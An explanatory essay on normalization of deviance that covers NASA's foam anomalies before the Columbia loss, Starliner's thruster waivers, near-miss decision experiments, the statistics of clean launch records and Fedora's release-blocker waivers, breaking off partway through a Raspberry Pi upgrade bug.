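While the Rogers Commission was investigating Challenger, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, described another recurring fault to show how well NASA managed risk. Pieces of insulating foam up to a foot long had come off the shuttle's fuel tank and damaged the underside of the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. Aldrich explained that NASA wanted to keep launching if it could, so its managers had discussed with the contractor how much damage technicians could repair. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same part of the shuttle struck Columbia's left wing at about 775 feet per second and broke a hole in its front edge. Hot gas entered through the hole when Columbia returned on 1 February, and the orbiter broke up about 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven people on board.

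### A requirement that no flight met

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) begins its history of the foam problem with the tank's design. The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Ice would have formed on bare metal and might have broken off at launch, so machines sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam. Workers sculpted thicker pieces by hand around some fittings, including the bipod, a pair of struts near the front of the tank that held the orbiter in place, with left and right foam ramps.

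NASA's engineers foresaw the danger of falling foam and wrote into the shuttle's specification that "no debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank", except for material that normally wears away in the heat of ascent. They designed the orbiter on the assumption that only tiny fragments would hit it, so its heat-resistant tiles and wing panels only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny that has fallen one foot.

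Columbia broke this requirement on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said that if they had known about the debris in advance, they would have had a hard time clearing the orbiter to fly. But debris hit the orbiter on all 113 of the programme's flights, leaving an average of 143 pits in the tiles per flight, 31 of them more than an inch across. Cameras recorded foam coming off the tank on 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had pictures.

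Tile damage was easy to see and technicians knew how to repair it, so engineers and managers came to treat foam strikes as a matter of cost and time between flights. NASA called this a "turnaround" issue, and first applied the term to foam at a readiness review in early 1990. Repairs restored the tiles but did not prevent foam from hitting a more vulnerable area on a later flight.

### What the labels meant

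When NASA classed a problem as an In-Flight Anomaly, a named part of the organisation had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. This was close to the launch constraint that Marshall had placed on the booster seals. To close an anomaly without eliminating its cause, staff could use one of several labels with official definitions:

- **In-family:** NASA had experienced, analysed and understood the problem before. Performance outside the specified limits could also qualify if the programme specifically approved it.
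- **Accepted risk:** NASA knew and understood the threat, could not completely eliminate it, and thought the circumstances unlikely to recur.
- **No safety-of-flight issue:** NASA knew and understood the threat, and it posed no danger to the crew or vehicle.

All three definitions required NASA to understand the problem, but engineers were still guessing at the causes of foam loss in 2003. Foam loss fitted "accepted risk" especially badly, since it happened on most flights and nobody could reasonably call a recurrence unlikely. If staff had applied the definitions strictly, they could not have used any of the labels to close the anomalies and would have had to study the foam or stop flying. Instead, they used the labels for problems that were familiar but not understood.

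### Seven losses from one ramp

Foam from the bipod ramps worried the investigators most, because its pieces were among the largest to hit the orbiter. The left ramp lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. The right ramp lost none on 66 flights, and NASA could not explain the difference.

| Flight | Foam lost at the left ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly |
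| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a patch up to 28 inches across | Blamed trapped gas and made vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Closed two anomalies with conflicting labels |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice the loss |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice the loss |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Declared no anomaly and asked for a study |
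| STS-107, January 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia's wing | Declared an anomaly afterwards |

Columbia flew five of these seven missions, which at first made the investigators suspect that NASA had missed an obvious pattern. They decided that Columbia's foam losses had probably just been photographed more often. Columbia had carried a camera aimed at the tank since before the Challenger accident, so NASA had pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights, compared with 14 of Discovery's 30. If the ramp lost foam at the same rate on the 41 flights without usable pictures, there would have been about four more foam losses.

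After STS-7, the closing documents described the tile repairs in detail but no correction to the foam. Engineers did look for a cause after STS-32R. They thought gas trapped in voids had blown the foam off, so they poked small holes in it to let the gas escape. NASA treated the foam this way for over a decade without confirming the cause. Tests after the loss of Columbia cast doubt on the theory, and when investigators cut open ramps from unused tanks, they found defects that nobody had known about.

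On STS-50, debris left a 9-by-4.5-inch gouge in a tile, the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two offices opened separate anomalies. The Integration Office in Houston, which dealt with the effects of one part of the shuttle on another, closed its anomaly two days before the next launch by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". It recorded its reasoning in Hazard Report 37, which noted that the damage was shallow. The External Tank Project in Alabama closed its own on the grounds that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue".

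These two conclusions contradict each other. An accepted risk is a danger the organisation has decided to tolerate, and someone ought to keep checking whether that decision still makes sense. If there is no safety issue, there is nothing to check. But NASA could close an anomaly under either label, so it could launch without deciding which office was right, and the disagreement lasted ten years.

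### Past flights as the baseline

The anomaly process was weakening in other ways too. In March 1992 NASA for the first time launched a mission, STS-45, before closing the foam anomaly from an earlier flight. The shuttle returned with two gouges in a reinforced carbon-carbon panel on the front edge of its right wing, the larger measuring 1.9 by 1.6 inches. These panels protected the wing from the most intense heat of re-entry. NASA closed the new anomaly as "unexplained" but "most likely orbital debris", although safety staff were still worried two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests later found fragments of steel, aluminium and titanium in the panel, so foam may not have caused the damage. But the gouges were evidence that debris could reach and damage the part of the wing that failed on Columbia.

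After two flights in 1993, NASA closed foam anomalies partly because the debris was "in-family". NASA was judging new damage against past damage, as it had with the booster seals, and the no-debris requirement no longer affected the decision.

This baseline did help engineers detect one real deterioration. In November 1997, STS-87 came back with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch. Engineers compared this with 71 similar flights and classed it as "out-of-family", meaning outside the range they expected. They found that the foam was breaking up earlier in the launch because of a new gas used to make it, which NASA had adopted to protect the ozone layer. Over nine flights, they thinned and vented the foam on the affected panels. NASA then closed the anomaly because losses had fallen to an "acceptable level", which according to the investigators was about the level before the change. Comparing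 flights with this baseline could not have shown engineers that an ordinary flight was also unsafe.

### STS-112 and a deadline after the launch

On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam came off the left ramp during the launch of STS-112 and tore a hole about four inches wide and three inches deep in the insulation on a booster. NASA's launch-photography analysts recommended classing the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done with every known earlier loss from the ramp. The control board, chaired by shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, refused and instead gave the External Tank Project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction by 5 December.

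The next flight, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. If NASA had treated the foam loss as an open anomaly rather than an action, it would have needed an answer before that launch. NASA later moved the action's deadline to after the planned return of STS-107, so two crews would fly before anyone had to explain why the foam had come off.

The External Tank Project still had to justify flying STS-113. At the readiness review on 31 October, its manager, Jerry Smelser, argued that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue and that only three ramps had lost significant foam in more than 100 flights. He added that the ramp's design had not changed and that the workers who made it each had over 20 years' experience. The claim about the design was wrong, and the workers' experience was not reassuring because experienced workers had also made the ramps that failed. Smelser also said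 that the probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The investigators pointed out that this meant the next ramp was just as likely to fail as the earlier ones.

NASA's headquarters safety office put the probability that no foam would come off the same area at 99%. It counted only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew of, which left out three earlier losses, and it treated the two ramps as equally likely to fail, although only the left one ever had. That made one loss among 122 ramps, a risk of less than 1%. Dividing all seven losses by the number of flights with usable pictures of the left ramp gives a risk of about 10%. The safety office could not have known about the two losses NASA had overlooked, or about Columbia's, but it had no good reason to exclude the three in its own records.

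The head of the safety office questioned the contradiction between Hazard Report 37 and the External Tank Project's position. After discussion, the review settled on "accepted risk". This label was more accurate because it meant foam could damage the orbiter, but it changed nothing about the flight. Engineers left the tank as it was and did not update the ten-year-old hazard report. NASA had procedures for revising such reports after a design change but not after an anomaly.

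Because the foam loss had not been classified as an anomaly, the readiness review for Columbia's last flight, STS-107, did not have to discuss it. NASA's rules required the review to cover unresolved anomalies but not unresolved actions, and the review documents contain no discussion of the foam. During the flight, the chair of the mission's management team asked to see the reasoning that had cleared STS-113, which she called "lousy" in an email.

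Schedule pressure probably contributed to the decision. NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it would launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Meeting that date would take ten flights in less than 16 months. A long delay to STS-113 would have disrupted this plan and kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. Senior managers denied any undue pressure, but the investigators found more support for the workers who described it. On the foam, the investigators concluded only that the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision on STS-112.

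### When definitions change the data

How NASA labeled foam strikes also determined what later engineers could find in the records. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's main problem database included foam strikes only if someone had declared them In-Flight Anomalies. An engineer searching it for a trend would have found fewer strikes than had occurred. As NASA became more tolerant of foam, fewer new strikes would enter the database, and the trend could appear to improve for that reason alone.

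Kennedy Space Center made a similar change to its rules for loose objects. The aerospace industry uses "foreign object damage" to mean the harm that stray tools and other loose items can do to a vehicle. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* includes a finding that Kennedy had split this term into two categories since 2001, one of them "much more permissive". The split did not cause the loss of Columbia. But if staff can put an object in the permissive category, they can report fewer serious cases even when the amount of debris stays the same. To compare the years before and after 2001, an inspector would have to combine the two categories.

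### Proving that a strike was dangerous

NASA's photo analysts discovered the foam strike on Columbia on the second day of the flight. It was larger than any they had seen, and their early estimates of the foam's size, speed and origin were very accurate. United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran much of the shuttle's operations, classed the strike as "out of family". As intended, this label obliged the contractor and NASA to form a joint team to assess the damage.

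The team needed pictures of the wing, and staff started three requests for agencies outside NASA to photograph Columbia in orbit. Managers asked who wanted the pictures and whether anyone had a "mandatory requirement" for them, and turned the requests down. They had entered the mission believing that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue, and a trusted expert agreed early on without doing any analysis.

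Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater. The piece of foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could reliably model, and the analyst running the model had little experience with it. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the team judged that the dense layer at the bottom of each tile would stop the foam. The team did not discuss damage to the carbon panels in its briefings to managers, and the managers did not ask about it, although both groups knew that the foam might have hit a panel.

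The engineers had to show that the foam strike was dangerous before they could get pictures, but they needed the pictures to show it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof. It argued that in an organisation with a sound attitude to safety, a manager would have asked someone to prove that Columbia was unharmed.

NASA had done better in 1988, when a large piece of booster insulation hit Atlantis on STS-27R and Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robot arm. The commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, said Atlantis looked "like it had been blasted by a shotgun". It had lost a whole tile and may have survived only because a thick aluminium plate lay underneath. Columbia did not carry an arm on its last flight, so outside pictures were even more important. If managers had confirmed serious damage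 before the seventh day of the flight, NASA might have been able to launch Atlantis as a rescue ship before Columbia's supplies ran out.

The managers' belief had some basis. Over 100 flights had survived debris, and later tests showed that the carbon panels were far tougher than the original specification required. But the same tests showed that foam could crack a panel or even punch a 16-by-17-inch hole in it. NASA could have run such tests years earlier. It also had a model for a more careful assessment in a 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback. They estimated that tile failures would destroy an orbiter on about one flight in 1,000, attributed 40% of that risk to debris, and found that a small share of the tiles accounted for most of the risk. Their study covered tiles, not the carbon panels, so it would not have predicted what happened to Columbia. If NASA had extended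 it to the panels and fired foam at a few of them, it would have had grounds to revise the no-debris rule or a strong reason to enforce it.

### An independent owner for waivers

By 2003, NASA's list of critical shuttle components included 4,222 in the two most serious classes, Criticality 1 and 1R. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters. More than 36% of these waivers, over 1,100, had gone ten years without anyone reviewing whether the reasons for them still held.

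The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put much of the blame on how NASA assigned responsibility. The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget, safety, technical requirements and waivers, so the people who decided whether to grant a waiver also had to answer for any delay if they refused. To separate these jobs, the board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by headquarters. It would be the "sole waiver-granting authority for all technical standards" and would independently verify launch readiness.

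It would also decide "what is and is not an anomalous event". For the foam problem, this power would have mattered more than control over waivers. Dittemore's board did not need a waiver to fly after STS-112, because it could classify the foam loss in a way that allowed the shuttle to launch. Under the proposed arrangement, the people classifying the loss would not have had a space station deadline to meet.

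NASA's record gave good reason to doubt that a new safety office would be enough. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for a safety office with direct authority, and NASA created one in 1986 but did not give it that authority. In 1990, government auditors complained that safety staff at the individual centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they oversaw. By 2003, one official in Houston represented his centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and was supposed to assess his own work independently.

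The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore asked NASA to produce a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again, and to report its progress to Congress each year. It expected the agency to be careful while the accident was fresh, but warned that its energy would "inevitably dissipate over time". The board accepted that standards would sometimes have to change, but only through a rigorous, safety-driven process.

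NASA now has a function called Technical Authority, and a crewed flight in 2024 put it under considerable strain.

### Starliner

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA bought its flights as a service and knew less about its design than about those of its own vehicles. On 5 June 2024, the capsule launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a mission of 8 to 14 days. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. The controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. After three months of analysis, NASA sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX Dragon capsule.

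Independent investigators appointed by NASA examined the flight in a 312-page report. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than NASA and Boeing had qualified them to withstand. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the mission, said that earlier investigations had often stopped short of the direct cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA closed the shuttle's foam anomalies in much the same way, by accepting a risk that nobody understood and relying on earlier flights that had ended safely.

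The record on waivers was also poor. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA from outside the agency, could not tell how a requirement on how many crew module thrusters could safely fail had been waived. The decision apparently lacked adequate flight or test data. Panel members had observed NASA's readiness reviews, so an ordinary engineer probably could not have traced the decision either. They worried that unclear roles could leave such choices to contractors, whose interests might differ from NASA's. One of the crew module's thrusters failed during the empty capsule's return, and the loss of one more would have killed anyone on board.

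An independent authority can refuse a waiver only if someone notices that the product needs one. SpaceQ (2026), summarizing the investigators' findings, describes a related failure with Starliner. The spacecraft was supposed to be able to leave orbit even after two faults in its propulsion system. It had lacked this ability since early in its development, but nobody identified the gap until shortly before the crewed launch.

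NASA handled the crew's return much better than it had handled the strike on Columbia. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel found that NASA's Technical Authority experts had "an appropriate voice", and that the agency had demanded proof that the return was safe instead of making dissenters prove that it was dangerous. But some people told the later investigators they felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others described yelling in meetings, and one compared opposing the return to "pushing a rock uphill".

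Both accounts could be accurate. The panel was judging the process as a whole, including the final decision by senior leaders, while the interviewees remembered the weeks of arguments before it. The outcome supports the panel, because NASA did refuse to put the crew on a vehicle whose risk it could not quantify. But NASA also gave up unusually little by being cautious. The astronauts had completed every objective that required them to be aboard, and a Dragon could bring them home if they stayed longer. Starliner is therefore a fairly weak test of whether an independent authority could stop a flight when the programme has no alternative.

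NASA also delayed classifying the flight as a mishap. Its most serious category, a Type A mishap, includes any unexpected loss of controlled flight and any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage. NASA put the flight in this category on 19 February 2026, citing the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage. Everyone involved had known about the loss of manoeuvrability for 20 months. During the mission, the agency declared neither a mishap nor a "high-visibility close call", a category for serious events that fall short of a mishap. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the safety panel, said in remarks reported by Gizmodo that the lack of a declaration contributed to an excessive period in which "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear". The investigators also wanted the flight classified as a mishap so that it would appear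 in NASA's mishap database, where future engineers could find it.

Isaacman said NASA had let its goal of having two companies that could carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. NASA's summary of the safety panel's next annual report, released six days after the mishap declaration, named technical authority as one of the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges. The panel recommended that NASA require timely declarations of mishaps and close calls.

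Isaacman also promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until NASA had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. By June 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, NASA had clarified who was responsible for what during missions and set up a team to oversee the propulsion tests. NASA and Boeing had closed 22 of the 28 anomalies from the crewed flight. They were still working on the overheating around the thrusters and had not set a date for the next launch, which would be uncrewed.

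## Experiments on how near misses change judgements of risk

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but by chance did not. The launch of STS-112 was a near miss because the foam that damaged a booster could have hit the orbiter instead. Historians can describe how NASA reacted to such events, but they cannot rerun them with a different outcome to see whether people would have judged the same decision more harshly. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school studied this question with experiments.

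### Rating managers and taking risks

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that avoided failure by luck. If luck is the only difference between a near miss and a failure, the manager's decisions were equally good or bad in both cases. But participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and rated the manager who failed significantly differently from both.

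Participants may have marked the lucky manager down a little, since the ratings were similar but not identical. Still, an organisation that promotes people on such ratings will reward some managers for luck. Dillon and Tinsley argued that both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn when nobody holds the manager to account for a near miss.

In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option themselves. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data about failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. They also used a computer simulation in which participants entered a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more readily because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

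Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that participants felt less danger without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering that estimate could have been reasonable, because a vehicle that has come through danger several times may be safer than the engineers thought. Statisticians call this kind of revision Bayesian updating, and Dillon and Tinsley considered it as an explanation. They speculated instead that people calculate a probability by following rules, while the feeling of risk comes from association, and a string of events that ended well has pleasant associations.

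If they are right, a launch gate can weaken without the change showing in its paperwork. A review board could write "10% chance of failure" on the form in both spring and autumn, but refuse the launch in spring and approve it in autumn.

### Follow-ups and replication

The effect also appeared when people's own homes and safety were at stake. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes studies by a team that included Dillon and Tinsley on decisions such as whether to buy flood insurance or evacuate before a hurricane. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against the next disaster if they had experienced a near miss.

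Near misses can make people either more or less willing to take risks, as the title of Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) implies. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people make riskier decisions when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who see the same event as a disaster that almost occurred have a reason to take more care. In later experiments, messages that stressed accountability, caution and the importance of the project made MBA students and NASA managers and contractors examine near misses more critically.

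Patient Safety Learning's *Resilience vs vulnerability* (2021) summarises a study by Jung and colleagues of near-miss reporting in radiation oncology. Psychological safety, the shared belief that people can speak up without suffering for it, made more difference to whether staff reported a near miss when the event had come closer to harming someone. Encouraging people to speak up may therefore do less to increase reporting of near misses that were further from causing harm, which are also the easiest to dismiss.

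Much of this evidence comes from Dillon, Tinsley and their collaborators, so work by other researchers matters. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (2021), Samuel Kirshner ran four studies, two of them on ratings of a manager after a near miss. He argued that people neglect how often such projects fail in general because the details of the case in front of them are more vivid. Participants he prompted to think concretely rated the manager more favourably than those he prompted to think abstractly. This fits and extends the original finding but does not replicate it, because these two studies compared styles of thinking, not near misses with successes and failures.

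Kirshner's explanation also relies on construal level theory, which holds, among other things, that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in many laboratories, using methods they had committed to in advance, and found limited evidence for it. One of the effects they estimated in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* was 0.006 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The result is the biggest problem for Kirshner's fourth study, which varied how distant in time the near miss was. Dillon and Tinsley's finding does not depend on the theory, but it would be better supported if an independent team replicated their comparison of the three managers with more participants.

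### What a clean record can prove

Even people who ignore their feelings and look only at the record can easily read too much into it. Suppose each launch under a waiver carries a 2% chance of serious harm. The chance that ten in a row go well is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so a manager who grants ten such waivers will probably see no serious harm.

The same calculation can be used to estimate the risk from the record. The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger's last launch. If the loss rate per launch is p, the probability of that record is (1 − p)²⁴. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.117, so at 95% confidence the record is compatible with any loss rate up to about 12% per launch. Dividing three by the number of launches without a loss gives a quick approximation of this limit, here 12.5%.

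| Launches in a row without a loss | Chance of this record if the true risk is 2% | Highest loss rate compatible with it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 24 | 62% | 12% |
| 87 | 17% | 3.4% |
| 149 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 299 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The third row is the number of shuttle flights between Challenger's last flight and Columbia's last. NASA lost two orbiters in the 113 flights up to Columbia's loss, or 1.8%, so a risk of 2% is a realistic example. NASA would have needed about 150 consecutive flights without a loss to rule out a risk above 2%.

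The last column gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Engineers can have good grounds for believing it is, but these must come from evidence outside the launch record, such as tests of the parts. The calculation also assumes that launches are independent and equally risky. Shuttle launches were not equally risky, and a long record of launches on mild days is weak evidence of the risk on a freezing one.

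A clean record is still some evidence of safety, and a near miss can be strong evidence of danger. To see how much depends on telling them apart, imagine a new rocket that is equally likely to have a good design or a bad one. These are the chances for a single launch:

| | Lost | Returns damaged | Returns undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good design | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Bad design | 10% | 50% | 40% |

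The rocket flies once and returns damaged. An engineer who records the damage should compare the chance of that result under a bad design (50%) with the chance under a good one (9%), which raises the probability of a bad design from 50% to about 85%. A manager who records only that the rocket came back compares 90% with 99%, which lowers the probability of a bad design slightly, to 48%. Before the flight, both would have put the chance of failure on the next launch at 5.5%. Now the engineer puts it at about 8.6% and the manager at about 5.3%. Both calculate correctly, but the manager wrongly counts a near miss as a success, as participants in the 2008 experiments tended to do when they rated managers.

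### A review of 33 studies

The experiments show individuals making a few decisions in an afternoon, whereas normalization of deviance is supposed to happen to whole organisations over years. The evidence that it does is mostly descriptive. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on it from high-risk industries in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. They searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 papers, of which 33 met their criteria. Fourteen of these were about healthcare, and most of the others covered oil and gas, other process industries, railways and aviation.

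Seven themes recurred: people getting used to risk, pressure to produce, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, the absence of bad consequences, and weak responses to early warnings. Sedlar and colleagues arranged them in a loop. Workers take a shortcut, often to keep up with demand, and nothing bad happens. They conclude that the rule was too cautious, the shortcut becomes normal practice, and the next shortcut departs from that practice instead of the original rule.

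The examples are often mundane. Clinicians may disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from anaesthesia so that the next operation can start sooner. On some railway journeys, drivers routinely travel under cautionary signals the whole way and have come to give them little weight. New safety equipment can also encourage shortcuts, because people assume it solves the problem and relax the older precautions.

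Sedlar and colleagues also compared industries. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only 3 of them mentioned people getting used to risk, compared with 8 of the 9 papers on energy and process industries. The researchers suggested that medicine's emphasis on individual blame may keep risky habits hidden. The counts may also reflect only what each paper's authors chose to write about, so they don't establish that nurses are more alert to danger than refinery workers.

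The review has considerable weaknesses, most of which Sedlar and colleagues acknowledged. Thirteen of the 33 papers were conceptual articles, and most of the rest reused accident reports, insurance claims or earlier case studies. One person did all the coding. The team used no formal tool to assess the papers' quality because, they said, such tools do not suit conceptual work. They described their model as preliminary and untested.

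Another problem is that they searched for phrases such as "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization", so they mainly found papers by people who already thought the idea applied. A researcher who studied a chemical plant for a year and saw its staff keep to the rules would have little reason to use such phrases, so the search would probably miss the result.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

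Most case studies of normalization begin with an accident and work backwards. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article for managers by the near-miss researchers, reported that multiple near misses had preceded "every disaster and business crisis we studied". Tinsley later wrote, more cautiously, that this was true of many, if not most, man-made disasters.

Neither statement shows how often a near miss leads to a disaster. Suppose 950 of 1,000 projects have near misses, and near misses are unrelated to disaster. If ten of the projects end in disaster, there is still a 60% chance that all ten had near misses beforehand. To find out whether near misses predict disasters, a researcher would also have to count near misses in the projects that ended well.

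The same problem affects several healthcare papers in the review by Sedlar and colleagues. Three of them analysed 34, 25 and 19 legal or insurance claims. Patients seldom file a claim when an operation goes well, so these studies would miss most successful operations in which the surgical team skipped the same checks.

Hindsight makes the selection harder to notice. Once investigators know which part failed, they can pick out the warnings about that part from thousands of reports about others. *On the Edge*, an article on how organisations stay within safety limits, points out that a nuclear meltdown is an obvious thing to avoid, but the conditions that lead to one are seldom as clear. Safety rules cover dangers people already know about, and the theory behind the rules is often incomplete.

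Case studies of accidents are still useful for showing how competent people came to accept a fault, and one as detailed as Vaughan's can be used to test rival explanations against the documents. But they cannot establish how common the process is or how much harm it does. Some papers in the review avoid part of this problem by studying ordinary work. One team observed and interviewed train drivers, and another interviewed pilots, who described getting used to flying in bad weather. These studies are good evidence that normalization happens where there has been no disaster, but they don't rule out that it is usually harmless. According to one of the oil and gas papers, shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems.

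To measure the harm, researchers would have to record how far similar sites depart from their rules, then compare the sites' later accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that this would take a great many sites or a very long time.

NASA's records allow a partial check on the experimental findings. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 analysis in which Dillon, Tinsley and two others tracked the anomalies reported on shuttle missions before and after each accident. Reports declined as successful missions accumulated, and the researchers attributed this to staff no longer regarding some events as anomalous. But reports would also have declined if engineers were steadily fixing problems, so telling the two explanations apart requires a separate measure of damage. Such a measure exists for the booster seals, which were damaged more often over time even as reviewers stopped calling the damage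 an anomaly.

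## Software releases: blocker exceptions, ignored test failures and error budgets

Most detailed records of weakened launch criteria exist because something went badly wrong. Fedora Linux, a free operating system sponsored by the software company Red Hat, is a useful exception. Its developers and testers decide in public meetings whether each new version is ready, and they publish the minutes even if the release turns out fine.

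### Fedora's go/no-go meeting

Before each Beta and Final release, Fedora's testers check the new version against written criteria. One criterion requires the installer to reject invalid disk layouts without crashing, and another requires upgrades from either of the previous two versions to work. Fedora wrote the criteria down to reduce subjective last-minute decisions, but it calls them "not set in stone" and expects to add requirements it has overlooked.

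A bug that violates a criterion is a blocker, which developers must fix before the release. Anyone can propose a blocker, and testers, developers and release engineers then accept or reject it, usually at a weekly public meeting. Under Fedora's rules, a comment on the bug must explain the decision and link to the record of the meeting. Rejected bugs keep a label, so anyone who proposes them again can see that the three groups have already considered them. A few kinds of bug block the release without a vote, including an installation image that never starts and a desktop background that is the same as in either of the last two versions.

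The three groups hold a go/no-go meeting shortly before the planned release date. Under Fedora's rules, the testers cannot approve a release if an accepted blocker remains unaddressed or testing is incomplete, and there is "no room for discretion". If the version fails, the release slips by a week.

The discretion comes from two exceptions, which let the groups waive a bug proposed five days or fewer before the meeting, or one that developers cannot practically fix in a reasonable time. The groups must agree that the bug violates the criteria before they can discuss shipping with it. People who want a waiver therefore have to admit that the product fails the criterion, which NASA's managers avoided doing after the foam loss on STS-112.

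When they consider a waiver, the groups can weigh how severe and visible the bug is, how many users it will affect, and whether the current version already has it. They can also weigh how late the release is, so each delay makes a waiver easier to justify.

Kamil Páral, a Red Hat employee who works on Fedora's testing, wrote on Fedora's mailing list in 2019 that formal exceptions would probably lead to more waivers. He still preferred formal exceptions to waiving bugs "without any real grounds". The following year Ben Cotton, a programme manager, pointed out a problem with the rule for late bugs. If a different bug delays the release anyway, developers gain another week, and the reason for the waiver may disappear. Cotton proposed that the waiver should then lapse, but the current rules don't include this.

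### Two meetings in April 2026

At Fedora's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2026) on 16 April, the groups refused to release version 44, which had four open blockers, including an installer crash with 31 open reports. Nobody proposed waiving all four.

Whether a bug on one model of computer violates a criterion depends on how many people the voters judge it to affect. At the same meeting, the groups rejected a report of a broken wireless chip because they found no other reports of it and a participant's computer had the same chip and worked. They split four to four over a laptop whose screen went black when its owner had to type the disk password, and postponed the decision.

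A week later, at the *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting #2* (2026), Fedora's groups had to decide whether to hold the release for a new version of Firefox that fixed 271 unspecified security problems. Fedora's criteria forbid known security bugs rated "important" or higher if an update after release cannot satisfactorily resolve them. Nobody knew whether any of the 271 was that serious. The groups decided it was more sensible to assume that at least one was and made the new Firefox a blocker, whereas NASA's managers had treated missing evidence about Columbia's wing as a reason to carry on.

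The groups then waived two bugs and approved the release. A user, tk2345_, had reported one that morning in *Anaconda fails to enforce min partition sizes for /boot, /boot/efi* (2026). The installer let people create startup partitions that were too small. Fedora waived this bug until the version 45 Beta, and developers closed it as fixed 15 days later. The other bug needed a fix from outside developers, who could not commit to delivering it in time. This second waiver appears in the minutes under the heading of bug 2448283, but the decision applies to bug 2453216, so anyone who looks up the waiver by its heading will find the wrong bug.

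The meeting also departed from the rules in ways that no waiver covered. Testers had not checked whether Fedora could be installed alongside Windows 11, and they had skipped some advanced storage tests because Red Hat had lost an employee. Participants called the coverage acceptable, although the rules give them no discretion over incomplete testing. No official release engineering representative was available, so two other participants jokingly stood in. These shortcuts were small and are recorded in the public minutes. But Fedora's exceptions cover bugs, not missing tests, so nobody had to set a date for running the tests or explain why the release could go ahead without them.

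### A bug that outlasted its waivers

In October 2023, Smith (2023) reported in *dnf system-upgrade fails on some RPi4 due to system boot date* that he could not upgrade his Raspberry Pi 4 computers from Fedora 38 to 39. The Pi 4 has no battery-powered clock, so it starts up with an old date. It normally gets the correct date over the network, but the program that does this does not run during an upgrade. The digital signatures on the new version's packages therefore appeared to be dated in the future, and the upgrade software rejected them. Older software had only warned about such dates.

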